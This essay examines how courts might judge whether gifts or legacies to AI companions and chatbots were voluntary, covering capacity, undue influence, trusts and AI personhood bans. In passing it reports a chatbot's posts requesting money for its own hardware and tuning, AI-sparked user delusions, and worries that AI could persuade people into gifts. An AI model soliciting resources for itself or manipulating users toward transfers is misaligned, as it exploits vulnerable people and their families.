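# Judging Whether a Gift to a Digital Mind Was Voluntary

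## What a gift to a digital mind is and when a gift counts as voluntary

People have begun to give money to AI systems, and a few now consider them when writing their wills. In an early example, from the summer of 2024, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey had released on the social network X to post jokes and musings. As the journalist Burt Helm tells it, Andreessen chatted and joked with the bot, flattered it, and then sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the money a grant and say that an anonymous developer then created a joke cryptocurrency named GOAT, whose value climbed to $300 million.

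Little in that story suggests that Andreessen was pressured. He invests in technology for a living, and according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, he knew the money was really going to Ayrey, who controlled the bot and could shut it down at any moment.

Gold, in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, reports that James, a married technology worker from upstate New York, began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT in May. By June he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison" and had spent nearly $1,000 on a computer system to do it. He believed that he was rescuing a sentient being, as Michigan Public (2026) also reported, and he now calls the episode an AI-induced delusion. Buying the computer was not a gift in the legal sense. But someone in that state of mind could just as easily have signed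 a transfer, and a court would then have had more reason to question whether his $1,000 was given voluntarily than whether Andreessen's $50,000 was.

### The terms

A digital mind is an AI system that has, or might have, experiences or interests that matter morally. Using the term does not imply that any existing system is one. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Carl Shulman write that it is "not obvious" whether present systems are conscious to some degree, and that many popular accounts of consciousness allow for the possibility.

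An AI companion is a conversational AI that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support. A general-purpose chatbot such as Claude can therefore become a companion through use. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes Vera, a woman in Massachusetts who took up AI in 2023 for chores such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025, she and a customised version of Claude had declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait.

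A gift is a transfer of property or decision-making power for which the giver receives nothing, or much less than its value, in return. Lawyers call the giver a donor, or a testator when the transfer happens by will. The definition includes decision-making power because people are already experimenting with such transfers. Life.ru's *Завещание XXI века* (2026) relays the case of a mother in Abu Dhabi who left instructions for her son's future guardians, with ChatGPT to help them with questions about his upbringing after her death. Her plan is a borderline case because the guardians would get advice from ChatGPT but still make the decisions.

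Wills raise the more ordinary problem of upkeep. Alaina Winters, a 59-year-old former communications lecturer, is preparing her will. She has asked a friend to tell Lucas, her partner on the companion app Replika, when she dies and to ask him what he would like to do next. il Giornale's *Dopo i matrimoni con i chatbot* (2026), a column retelling her story from the Guardian, notes that users cannot transfer their Replika, ChatGPT or Claude accounts and that someone has to keep paying the subscription. A giver in her position might want to leave money for this. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law’s Beneficiary Problem*, thinks American law most likely already permits a trust for the perpetual maintenance of an AI companion, whether or not an AI system can own anything.

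### What makes consent valid

A gift is voluntary when the giver is able to decide, understands the gift, and has not chosen it because of improper pressure, deception or exploitation. These are the three usual conditions of valid consent. The ability to decide is the mental capacity to take in the relevant information, weigh it and settle on a choice. Understanding concerns the particular gift, including how much it is, who gets it, whether the giver can take it back, and what the giver will have left to live on. The third condition rules out only controlling influence, since other people influence almost every gift. A widow who leaves her house to the son who visits on Sundays has been influenced by his visits, but no court would find the gift involuntary for that reason.

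Courts use a similar list when they review transfers between spouses. A spouse who gained an advantage must show that the other acted freely and voluntarily, with full knowledge of the facts and a complete understanding of the transfer's effect (*The Few and Varying Published Decisions on the Presumption of Undue Influence*). To decide whether the other spouse acted freely, judges consider that spouse's mental ability along with any evidence of coercion or fraud.

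Courts scrutinize gifts more closely than bargains. When someone sells a house at roughly the market price, the price is some evidence that they were looking after their own interests. A giver chooses to end up poorer, and on paper a gift extracted from a victim looks the same. Courts therefore have to look beyond the document for a motive such as affection, gratitude or belief in a cause. English judges ask whether the ordinary motives of the relationship explain the transfer. Undoing a gift also tends to harm the recipient less than undoing a sale, since the recipient paid nothing for it, though this may not be true if they have already spent the money in good faith.

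### The legal grounds, and who can use them

Four doctrines do most of the work when someone attacks a gift.

Capacity is the mental ability the law requires for a particular decision. A person may have enough capacity to buy groceries but not to make a will or a large gift.

Undue influence is influence that overcomes a person's free judgement, or abuses a relationship of trust, to obtain a transfer. RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* defines it briefly as "unfair persuasion". MacKenzie, Blum and Swanda stress in *Influence* that the doctrine protects givers whose age, inexperience, dependence or weakness leaves them vulnerable to a wrongdoer.

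Duress is an improper threat that leaves the victim no reasonable alternative to agreeing. Threatening to delete someone's beloved companion unless they pay might qualify, depending partly on whether the person making the threat was entitled to delete the companion anyway.

Unconscionability means taking advantage of someone's serious disadvantage, or enforcing grossly unfair terms, in a way courts will not uphold. It does not require a threat or a relationship of trust.

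A gift that fails one of these tests is usually voidable, which means it stands until the giver, or someone entitled to act for the giver, gets a court to set it aside. A giver who has recovered from an infatuation may decide to let the gift stand. Wills are a partial exception, because a court that finds the testator lacked capacity will give the will no effect.

The giver can challenge a gift while alive, and a guardian can do so for a giver who has lost capacity. After a death, the challenge usually falls to the executor or to people who would otherwise have inherited. A stranger cannot challenge a gift merely because they find it distasteful to leave money to a chatbot. The American Law Institute's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024) recounts a typical case, in which disinherited beneficiaries challenged a change to a trust that their father and stepmother had created.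 In a District of Columbia dispute (D.C. Courts, 2017), a daughter alleged that her brother had unduly influenced their mother and so gained control of a quarter of her estate, which he then placed in a charitable foundation. The person accused of undue influence was therefore not the recipient of the money, which is likely to happen with AI too, since a chatbot may talk to the giver while a company receives the money.

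The challenger normally carries the burden of proof. The main exception is the presumption of undue influence, which arises when the challenger shows both suspicious circumstances and a confidential or fiduciary relationship (one in which the giver relied on the other party's loyalty). The recipient then has to answer the presumption. Stare Decisis' *Issues in trust & estate litigation* (2018) urges lawyers to look for this exception from the outset.

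The standard of proof depends on the recipient. A spouse needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. California requires clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, from certain recipients. Public.Law's *CA Prob Code Section 21380* lists the carer of a dependent adult as one of them, if the adult signed the document while the carer was providing services or within 90 days before or after. A gift to someone outside that list can still be challenged under the older judge-made rules on menace, duress, fraud and undue influence, which the California Law Revision Commission says the statute supplements.

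### Voluntary, wise, deserved

People arguing about AI companions easily confuse whether a gift was voluntary with whether it was wise or whether the recipient deserved it. A retired teacher who gives her savings to a badly run donkey sanctuary may be acting freely, though foolishly. If she gives them to an excellent hospital because her nephew has threatened her, she has not chosen freely, even though the money has gone to a good place.

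The questions are related, though. A gift that leaves the giver unable to pay the rent is a suspicious circumstance, so folly can be evidence of pressure, even though it is not enough on its own to set a gift aside. Whether the digital mind deserved the gift can bear on whether the giver understood what she was doing. If she gave because she believed that her companion could suffer, a court would want to know where the belief came from and whether somebody with an interest in the money had planted it. The court should be slow to call the belief itself a misunderstanding, because informed people disagree so much about machine consciousness. It could more readily treat James's belief that he was freeing a god as a misunderstanding, and he has since disowned that belief.

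### Two ways to get it wrong

*A Donor's Rights to Disposition of Assets Versus Undue Influence Protection* describes how the law has to balance letting people give to those closest to them with protecting elderly people who are susceptible to undue influence, fraud and incapacity. A court can err by upholding a gift that someone extracted from the donor, or by striking down one freely given because the recipient is unpopular.

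If the court upholds an extracted gift, the giver loses the property and perhaps the means to live. The family loses an inheritance and may have to support the giver. The digital mind may gain very little if its operator keeps the money, and the operator learns that extracting gifts is profitable.

If the court strikes down a freely made gift, the giver loses control over their own property in what may have been one of the most important decisions of their life. Relatives collect money that the giver had decided not to leave them. The recipient loses something only if it has experiences, which no court can currently determine. If it does have them, losing money meant to keep it running might end its existence.

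The second error is easier to overlook at present because there are good reasons to worry about the first. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2026, 16 of which became law, and lists delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide among the harms behind them. But Sara Megan Kay, who has had a Replika partner since 2021, told Axios, "We're lonely, not stupid" (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026). Her saying so proves little about any particular gift, since a manipulated giver would probably say the same, but it is a fair objection to treating the relationship itself as proof of incapacity.

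If a court wrongly cancels a voluntary gift, a living giver can make it again with independent advice (advice from someone with no stake in the gift). Extracted money is harder to restore because it has often gone by the time a court acts. This seems a reason to lean towards caution while the giver is alive, but it no longer applies after the giver dies, when nobody can ask them again.

### A worthy recipient and an able persuader

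*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the case for taking digital minds seriously as recipients. Its central concept is the super-beneficiary, a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The paper lists nine ways a digital mind might become one. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as many months of life. A mind on fast enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Engineers might also build minds whose pleasures do not fade with repetition, or whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy. Some of these routes count only on particular theories of well-being, but Shulman and Bostrom think that together they make super-beneficiaries a fairly robust prospect for a technologically mature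 future. They say only that digital minds might already exist "to a very limited extent" today.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet the first route they list is rapid copying, which increases the number of claimants without benefiting any one of them. The billions of other minds that might someday exist give a person no extra reason to leave money to one companion. The objection does not apply to cheap upkeep or speed.

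Shulman and Bostrom also offer two reasons not to dismiss a digital recipient without consideration. The first is a principle of non-discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. The second is that most people think they may favour members of their own community over strangers, and an AI that has become part of someone's social life, such as a personal assistant, may be closer to that person than a human on the other side of the world.

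On a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to give everything they have to super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, often treat giving away one's own possessions as supererogatory (good but beyond duty) and redistributing other people's as impermissible. On such a view, the moral status of a transfer depends mostly on whether it was voluntary. Sending $50,000 to a digital mind is generous if the owner of the money chose to do it, and close to theft otherwise.

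The worry about persuasion comes from Bostrom and Shulman's 2023 paper. They suggest that humans "might be easily persuadable by powerful AIs", or by other humans using them, and that society may need stronger standards for informed consent. They also describe a trap in which a person accepts a change in motivation without foreseeing its drawbacks, then no longer wants to go back because of the new motive. They present these ideas very tentatively, as propositions for discussion, and offer no measurements of how persuasive AI systems are.

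The papers describe a possible recipient that has a very strong claim to the money and a very good chance of getting it without the giver choosing freely. A court cannot infer either from the other, because a deserving mind might manipulate the giver, and a system with no inner life might be very persuasive. Skill at persuasion also does not show that anyone misused it. A digital mind that truthfully explains how much good the money would do it has offered the giver a reason, much as a charity does.

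A judge considering a disputed gift would first establish who receives it, because the $50,000 "for the bot" may belong to a man in New Zealand. The judge would then consider the giver's mental capacity, followed by undue influence. When the recipient is an AI, judging undue influence requires evidence on how strongly people become attached to AI companions and how far AI systems can change their beliefs and choices. Next, the judge would check for threats, false claims and exploitation. Even if the gift passes all these tests, there can still be a philosophical question of whether a wish that an AI helped to form is the giver's own. Gifts of authority need separate treatment because the giver hands over future decisions along with present property. A giver who wants any of these gifts to last would be wise to take precautions before making it.

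## Establishing who receives the gift

No AI system can currently hold property in its own name. Banks open accounts for people and for bodies the law treats as persons, such as companies, and a chatbot is neither. When someone leaves money to a chatbot called "Lucas", a person or an organisation will hold it, and an examiner first needs to know which person or organisation that is.

Identifying the recipient settles whom to sue and whether any money is left to recover. It also shows who had a motive to encourage the gift, which matters most when the companion's developer receives the money. Finally, it bears on whether the giver understood what she was doing. If she believed that her companion would own the money, she was wrong about a basic feature of the gift. She might have given it anyway if she only wanted to keep the companion running, but a court would want to ask whether she would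 have.

### Paying the developer

The easiest way to give money to a companion is to pay the company that runs it. Most such payments are purchases. A user who pays for a month's subscription gets a month of service, so there is no gift to examine unless the price is extremely high. Sending the same company $50,000 "for Lucas" is different, because the company owes nothing in return. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington argues that users may feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are really in one "with a tech company". Some users would say that misdescribes their feelings, but it is correct about where the money goes.

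The company can spend an outright gift on salaries or advertising. A note asking it to keep Lucas running forever is only a request, unless the company accepted it as a condition. The company may also fail. Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *You can't rent continuity* (EshAlora, 2026) reports that a court-supervised sale will decide whether the platform survives, and that a week after the filing the company had not said who would get its users' chats. Someone who had made the company an outright gift would have no claim in the bankruptcy, while someone who had prepaid for ten years of service would be a creditor but would probably recover only part of the money.

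Audiences pay AI performers in much the same way. Viewers subscribe and donate to Neuro-sama, an AI character who streams on Twitch, but the channel belongs to the programmer known as Vedal, and Twitch takes a share. Many viewers are paying for a show and know that a human runs it. A $5 tip needs no inquiry, but a viewer who sends thousands of dollars because the character seems to need the money is closer to the cases that concern a court. The person to question would be the channel's owner.

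### Leaving money to a human custodian

Other givers would rather trust a person. il Giornale mentions David, a married Canadian who worries about what will become of Allie, his companion on ChatGPT, and is thinking of entrusting her to his wife or a friend. Clara, a 51-year-old Englishwoman, wants her children to have Julien, a chatbot she has trained on her memories and personality. Her children are the recipients and Julien is the gift, though her plan may look like a gift to a digital mind.

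David's plan, like leaving money for a pet's care, may not bind the person who inherits the money. *A 74-Year-Old Leaves Her Dog to a Neighbor in Her Will* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes a widow who left her beagle to a neighbour along with cash for the dog's care. The law treats the dog as property, and the neighbour had no obligation to spend the cash on him. If the will made an outright gift of $20,000 to a friend "to look after Allie", the friend could also cancel the subscription the next day and keep the money. Even a faithful friend might be unable to take over the subscription, because the account is not transferable.

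This arrangement gives the custodian a conflict of interest, because he keeps any money he doesn't spend on the chatbot. The conflict isn't evidence that he pressured anyone. But if he also suggested the gift or drafted the will, an examiner should treat the case primarily as a gift to a human and consider the chatbot's role second.

### Companies and foundations

A giver can also put the money into a company or foundation whose stated aim is to support the AI. The organization then owns the money, and the people who control the organization decide how to use it. Control may be hard to trace. In a company, for example, one person might hold the shares, another might have the power to appoint directors, and a third might sell the company computing services at a price they set themselves.

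The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company could operate with no human members, under an agreement that requires it to follow software's decisions. If courts accepted this, an AI system would control the company's property without owning it. Someone would still have written the agreement and would probably run the software, so an examiner should start with that person.

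Charitable foundations get more supervision than other foundations because state attorneys general can act against directors who misuse charitable funds. But keeping one person's companion running is probably not a charitable purpose, while research into the welfare of digital minds might be. Someone who gives money to keep a companion running may instead end up funding that research or the founder's salary.

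### Wallets run by AI agents

Cryptocurrency comes closest to letting an AI system hold money. A wallet has no named owner, and anyone who knows its private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it. A developer can give that key to an AI agent, which can then make payments without anyone's approval.

When an AI agent can make payments from a bitcoin wallet, a human usually could too. The developer may have kept a copy of the key, or may be able to rewrite the agent's instructions or shut down its server. If engineers seal the key inside secure hardware so that nobody can read it, it is hard to say who has received the gift. A court might hold that the developer did, by setting up the arrangement, or that the gift failed because it had no recipient. Even if the giver persuades the court that the gift failed, they may not get the bitcoin back, because nobody can reverse a payment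 without the cooperation of whoever controls the receiving wallet.

In July 2024, Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey had trained partly on transcripts of his own conversations with AI systems. In a public exchange with Andreessen, the bot's posts requested money for its own hardware, further tuning of its model and some financial security. Andreessen offered an unconditional one-off grant and paid it in bitcoin to an address that the bot posted. Ayrey was the real recipient of the money, and the bot was only semi-autonomous because he could choose which of its drafts to publish.

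Much larger sums followed after the GOAT token appeared in October 2024, when people sent GOAT and other new tokens to the wallet associated with the bot. The holdings were soon worth more than $1 million. In late October, hackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote their own token. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion in November, but it lost most of that value over the following year. Ayrey has since worked on a non-profit body to look after the bot and its assets until the law allows an AI to own them.

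An examiner would treat these transfers differently. Andreessen's grant was a gift, and he knew who was behind the bot. Many people who sent tokens hoped the bot would mention the tokens to its followers and drive up the price, so they were paying for publicity. Someone who sent savings believing the bot was a captive mind buying its freedom would have the best case for getting the money back, and would have to bring it against Ayrey.

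### Trusts for a companion's upkeep

In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds property and must use it for someone or something else. This seems the best fit for a giver like Alaina Winters if she wants to provide for Lucas without giving the money to his developer. But traditionally, a trust needs identifiable beneficiaries who can go to court to enforce it. English judges set this rule in *Morice v Bishop of Durham* in 1804, and in England a private trust for a purpose is still generally void unless the purpose is charitable, with a few exceptions for things like animals and graves.

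Crawford points out that American law has moved further and now permits trusts for animals, cryopreserved remains and other non-charitable purposes, none of which involves a beneficiary who could sue. She argues that the old rule was meant to ensure that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee, not to settle which lives a trust should benefit. If she is right, the lack of a human beneficiary is not in itself a reason to forbid a trust for an AI companion, provided there is another way to monitor the trustee. Her conclusion that such trusts are "most likely" already lawful doesn't depend on whether the companion is conscious.

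Crawford's account of the rule also explains why enforcement is weak. The giver is dead and the companion has no right to sue. The relatives who will get whatever remains when the trust ends have reason to complain if the trustee overspends, but not if the trustee lets the companion lapse. She argues that as trust law has shifted from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out the giver's wishes, it has displaced the people who held rights and concentrated discretion in trustees. In *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (2026), she traces a related trend in private trusts, where "silent" trusts keep beneficiaries uninformed and limit what courts see.

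The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, offers a partial remedy. It lets the giver name an enforcer, or a court appoint one, who can make the trustee carry out the trust's purpose. Choosing an enforcer for an AI companion is awkward because the developer knows most about whether the companion is running properly but is also the business the trustee pays.

Crawford proposes renaming and reclassifying purpose trusts and adding stricter duties for trustees, more oversight, time limits, and caps on how much property anyone can put in them. The stricter duties and oversight seem hard to object to, because they help carry out what the giver wanted. Caps and time limits reduce the damage when a court mistakenly upholds a gift that somebody extracted, but they also cut down gifts that people made freely. A time limit may also set the date on which the companion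 stops existing, which matters if it has morally relevant interests.

### What pet trusts can and cannot teach

Every American state now has a statute allowing trusts for pets. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a pet trust ends when the animal dies, and a court can release any money beyond what the animal's care requires. In a famous example, Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her Maltese, Trouble. In 2008 a Manhattan judge, Renee Roth, cut this to $2 million. The dog's carer had estimated its costs at about $190,000 a year, including $100,000 for security and his own fee of $60,000. At that rate, $2 million would have lasted about ten years. Trouble died in December 2010.

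The case is famous but provides limited evidence about voluntariness. The cut accompanied a settlement with two disinherited grandchildren, who had questioned whether Helmsley was of sound mind when she made her will. This makes it hard to separate the view that $12 million was too much for a dog from doubts about Helmsley's mental capacity. An examiner should still treat these as separate questions, because a court can reduce an excessive trust under the statute without finding that the giver lacked capacity or was pressured.

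Trimming a trust for an AI companion would be harder than trimming one for a dog. A dog's needs are limited, and many shops sell dog food. A $20 monthly subscription for an AI companion would total $5,040 over 21 years, the longest that the Uniform Trust Code allows for most non-charitable purpose trusts. But only one company may be able to supply a particular companion, and it could raise the price once it learned that a trust was paying. There is also no obvious limit to how much a digital mind could use. If more computing power gives it more life, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest it might, then "enough for its care" might mean the whole estate.

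Dogs are also easier to identify than AI companions. A trustee can tell whether Trouble is alive, but a companion may change whenever its developer replaces the underlying model. EshAlora describes each new version as a creature with a slightly different temperament, and some users mourn the old one. A trust deed would have to specify whether the trustee must preserve the chat history, the personality or one particular model. If the developer withdraws a model that the deed requires, the trust's purpose may become impossible, and the money would then go to whoever is next entitled to it.

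### State bans on AI personhood

Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law bars anyone from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. Utah's House Bill 249, from 2024, forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for a similar list of entities. Even without these laws, a will leaving a house directly to a chatbot could not make the chatbot its owner in either state. Neither law specifies who gets the house instead.

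These laws probably do not affect upkeep trusts. Both deny personhood to animals as well as AI, yet pet trusts are lawful in both states because the trustee owns the property and the animal needs no legal status. The same reasoning should apply to a trust for an AI companion, although no court appears to have ruled on it.

The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* would go much further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" in state law and bar them from owning or controlling any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. The ban on control would cover a wallet run by an AI agent even if a human legally owned the wallet. The bill would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company's director or manager, which would rule out at least some versions of the company without human members. Its sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett,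 told a reporter that a talking donkey would still not be a human, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025).

The bill's most important provision for gifts would legally assign all assets "associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". For Truth Terminal, Ayrey fits all of those descriptions. For a companion app, they might fit the company that trained the model, the company that sells the app, or conceivably the user who set up the character, in which case the user's gift would go straight back to the user. The bill expressly voids marriages to AI systems and their appointment to company offices, but it has no such wording for gifts. A court would have to decide whether a legacy to Lucas fails, leaving the money to the other heirs, or passes to the company behind him. The second outcome would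 be strange for a bill meant to hold companies responsible for their products, since a developer whose chatbot had coaxed someone into leaving it a legacy could use the statute to claim the money.

The legal status of a trust for an AI companion's upkeep would also be uncertain, because its funds are arguably "associated with" an AI system even though a trustee owns them. A law declaring AI nonsentient would not settle whether the giver chose freely, because a person can freely make a gift based on a belief that the legislature rejects.

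The bill looks unlikely to pass. The Technology and Innovation Committee held three hearings on it, the last on November 13, 2025 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*). Evans reported that Claggett promised amendments at the time to tighten the definition of AI. A year later, eight AI bills were sitting in the same committee, which Claggett chairs. Ford (2026) wrote in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that major AI rules were unlikely before the end of the year. Bills that have not passed by then lapse with the legislative session, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce them.

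### Questions for the examiner

Whatever the route, the examiner can begin with the documents and the bank or blockchain records, and try to answer these questions:

- Who can move the money today without anyone else's permission? For a wallet, this means everyone who has the key or can change the software that uses it.
- Who can alter the AI, or switch it off? If that person also holds the money, the giver was depending entirely on their goodwill.
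- Who keeps whatever the AI's upkeep doesn't use up, and who sets the price of the upkeep?
- Did anyone who stood to profit write, tune or approve what the AI told the giver? A yes here is the most serious conflict of interest, and the examiner should ask for the instructions given to the AI as well as the chat logs.
- Who would notice if the money went elsewhere, and would they have the right to sue?
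- What did the giver believe about all this when she made the gift? If she knew that a company would get the money and gave it anyway, the company's profit is much less troubling than if she thought she was putting it into Lucas's hands.

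## Testing the giver's mental capacity

Once an examiner knows where the money went, they can assess the giver's mental capacity. Capacity can vary by day and by decision, so judges consider the giver's capacity at the time she made the gift.

### The test for wills

English courts still judge wills by a test from 1870. John Banks, who had once been confined in a county asylum, believed that evil spirits were pursuing him, along with a man named Featherstone Alexander, who was dead. In December 1863 he made a will in favour of his niece, who lived with him. His heir later argued that a man with such delusions could not make a will at all. The Queen's Bench, in *Banks v Goodfellow*, disagreed and upheld it. Under the test that Chief Justice Cockburn set out, a testator must:

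- understand the nature of making a will and its effects. Someone providing for an AI companion has to grasp that the money will leave her estate when she dies.
- understand the extent of her property. A rough idea is enough.
- be able to comprehend and appreciate the claims she ought to consider, which usually means those of her close family. She can reject them.
- have no disorder of the mind that poisons her affections, perverts her sense of right or stops her using her natural faculties, and no "insane delusion" that leads her to make a gift she would not otherwise have made.

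The third requirement is likely to matter most when the recipient is a chatbot. Cockburn drew on *Harwood v Baker*, an earlier case in which a dying man left everything to his second wife. The judges there considered whether he could remember his other relatives, understand their claims and deliberately decide to exclude them. They worried that one person "may be so forced upon the attention of the invalid" that he forgets everyone else. A companion that talks to a housebound woman for six hours a day could have that effect without anyone intending it. She passes this part of the test if she explains that her sons are comfortable and nobody else will pay for Lucas, but she fails if she can't remember that she has sons.

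Banks showed his competence by handling ordinary business. On the day he gave instructions for his will, he added up his cottage rents, offered his agent a seven-year lease at £76 a year and refused to accept a cheque for part of a payment because there was no bank nearby. Bank statements and chat logs could provide similar evidence today.

Earlier judges had reasoned that the mind is indivisible, so any delusion made a person incapable. Cockburn replied that the only good reason to deny someone capacity is that they cannot take the relevant considerations into account. But he also thought that courts should greatly distrust a will once there is proof that the testator had delusions, and even more so if the will passes over close relatives, as a will that benefits a chatbot often will.

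### The statutory tests

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a second English test. According to LexisPSL's *Challenging lifetime dispositions* (2018), a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. Any one of these inabilities is enough. A person without such an impairment or disturbance does not lack capacity under the Act, however reckless the gift. Nelsons' *The Test For Capacity & Undue Influence On Lifetime Gifts* lists the related principle that nobody should treat a person as incapable merely because their decision is unwise.

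Which test applies depends mainly on whether the giver is alive. The Court of Protection uses the Act to decide whether a living person can make a will, while judges use *Banks* after a death, according to Legal Futures' *Electronic wills at heart of overhaul of 188-year-old law*. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended using the Act for both. The Act presumes capacity, whereas judges looking back at a gift often require the recipient to prove it, as Anthony Gold's *Mental Capacity to make a Gift* explains. Using the Act could therefore change who keeps the gift when the evidence of the giver's mental state is unclear.

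California also presumes capacity. Its rules, reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 810*, require courts to look for a deficit in a specific mental function instead of relying on a diagnosis. The deficit may affect alertness, information processing, thought or mood, and delusions are one sign of disordered thought. It counts only if it significantly impairs the person's ability to understand and appreciate the consequences of the type of decision in question. A challenger must also show a link between the deficit and the gift. For example, a woman's panic attacks on aeroplanes would not show that she lacked the capacity to make a gift to a chatbot, because the two are unrelated.

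For decisions other than wills, section 812 requires the giver to understand and appreciate the rights and duties involved, the probable consequences for herself and others, and the significant risks, benefits and reasonable alternatives. So a giver who wants to keep a companion running should be able to compare paying its developer $50,000 once with paying the subscription each month. The standard for wills is lower. Public.Law's *Probate Code section 6100.5* requires the testator to understand what a will does, know what she owns, and remember her close relatives and anyone else whose interests the will affects. It also has a separate rule on delusions.

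### Larger gifts need more understanding

The leading English case on lifetime gifts is *Re Beaney* (1978), which ICLR's *In re Beaney, decd* summarises. A mother of three with senile dementia transferred her house, her only valuable asset, to one daughter. The judge, Martin Nourse, asked whether she could have understood the transfer if somebody had fully explained it to her, and held that the gift was void.

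According to a judgment quoted in the High Court of Justice's *Corinne Blythe v Stephanie Blythe* (2023), a trivial gift requires only a low degree of understanding. Giving away one's only valuable asset requires as much understanding as making a will, because it leaves almost nothing for the will to dispose of. Otherwise, relatives who feared that an ailing parent would fail the test for wills could have the parent sign everything over instead.

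Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia has £400,000 in total:

| Gift to the companion's developer | Share of her wealth | What she must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 0.05% | That she is giving money away and will not get it back |
| £40,000 | 10% | Also who receives it, and how it affects her future living costs |
| £380,000 | 95% | Everything she would need to understand to make a will, including what her children might expect |

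The percentages are only illustrative, since Nourse set no thresholds. The same £40,000 would call for the highest level of understanding if she had only £42,000. An examiner who looked only at single payments would also miss that a giver who sends £1,000 a month for five years has given away £60,000.

It isn't always obvious how to measure the share of a giver's assets that a gift takes. Roland Blythe, who had dementia, transferred £200,000 to one of his daughters in 2015. This was about four-fifths of the savings shown in the bank records before the court, but only about half of his wealth counting his share of his home, later valued at £153,000. For a giver who needs somewhere to live, the share of savings is probably the better guide to how much the gift would hurt.

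### When a false belief is a delusion

A person can know exactly what she owns and who her children are, and still make a gift because of a delusion. Broadly, under the insane-delusion rule, a court will set aside a gift if the giver held a fixed false belief, had no evidence for it, and would not have made the gift without that belief. Winet (2023), in *Elusive Lucidities*, traces the rule to cases such as *Dew v Clark*, in which an English court struck down the will of a father who thought his daughter was the special property of Satan.

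Winet illustrates the last condition with a man who believes he is Napoleon but knows what property and heirs he actually has. If he leaves money to the French Foreign Legion, the court has to ask whether he did it because he thought he was the emperor. If he had long admired the French army, the gift could still be valid.

English and American judges describe delusions a little differently. In 2021 an English judge held that a delusional belief must be irrational and fixed as well as false, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Clitheroe v Bond*. A challenger who has other evidence that the belief was fixed need not prove that nobody could have talked the person out of it. Psychiatrists add further criteria. Hicks (2021), in a presentation on the case, quotes an expert who defines a delusion as having a "morbid origin" and being inconsistent with the patient's cultural or educational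 background.

California makes delusions harder to prove. Kay Pearson, who died in 2016 at 90, left about $2 million to St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and disinherited her son and two granddaughters. She believed that the granddaughters wanted her out of the way to get her money. To invalidate a gift, the statute requires a mental health disorder as well as a delusion, and the appeal court upheld hers because there was substantial evidence that she had no such disorder when she signed. Midpage's *Eyford v. Nord* also lists older decisions under which even slight evidence for a belief stops it from being a delusion. Pearson had some evidence, since her relatives had sought powers of attorney and access to her bank accounts while she was recovering from a confused spell in hospital.

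### Believing that a chatbot is conscious

Under these rules, the belief that a chatbot is conscious is not in itself a delusion, because a challenger would have to prove it false and nobody knows how. Some evidence also supports the belief, though it may be weak. The philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of early 2023 were conscious at under 10%, which is low but presumably far higher than the chance he would give for a household appliance.

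*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public on when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that they would exist by 2024 and a 25% chance by 2034. The public's median estimates were 5% and 30%. A giver who was certain in 2024 that her companion had feelings was therefore far from the typical researcher's view. But AI researchers are not necessarily experts on consciousness, and courts do not treat a belief as insane just because most specialists think it improbable.

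Many ordinary people also take the idea seriously. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans about ChatGPT, and 67% thought there was at least some possibility that it had experiences, though this figure includes people who thought the chance was tiny. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, about one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Such surveys cannot show that the belief is true, but they make it hard to argue that it is foreign to the giver's culture. The belief is probably more common now, because far more people use chatbots.

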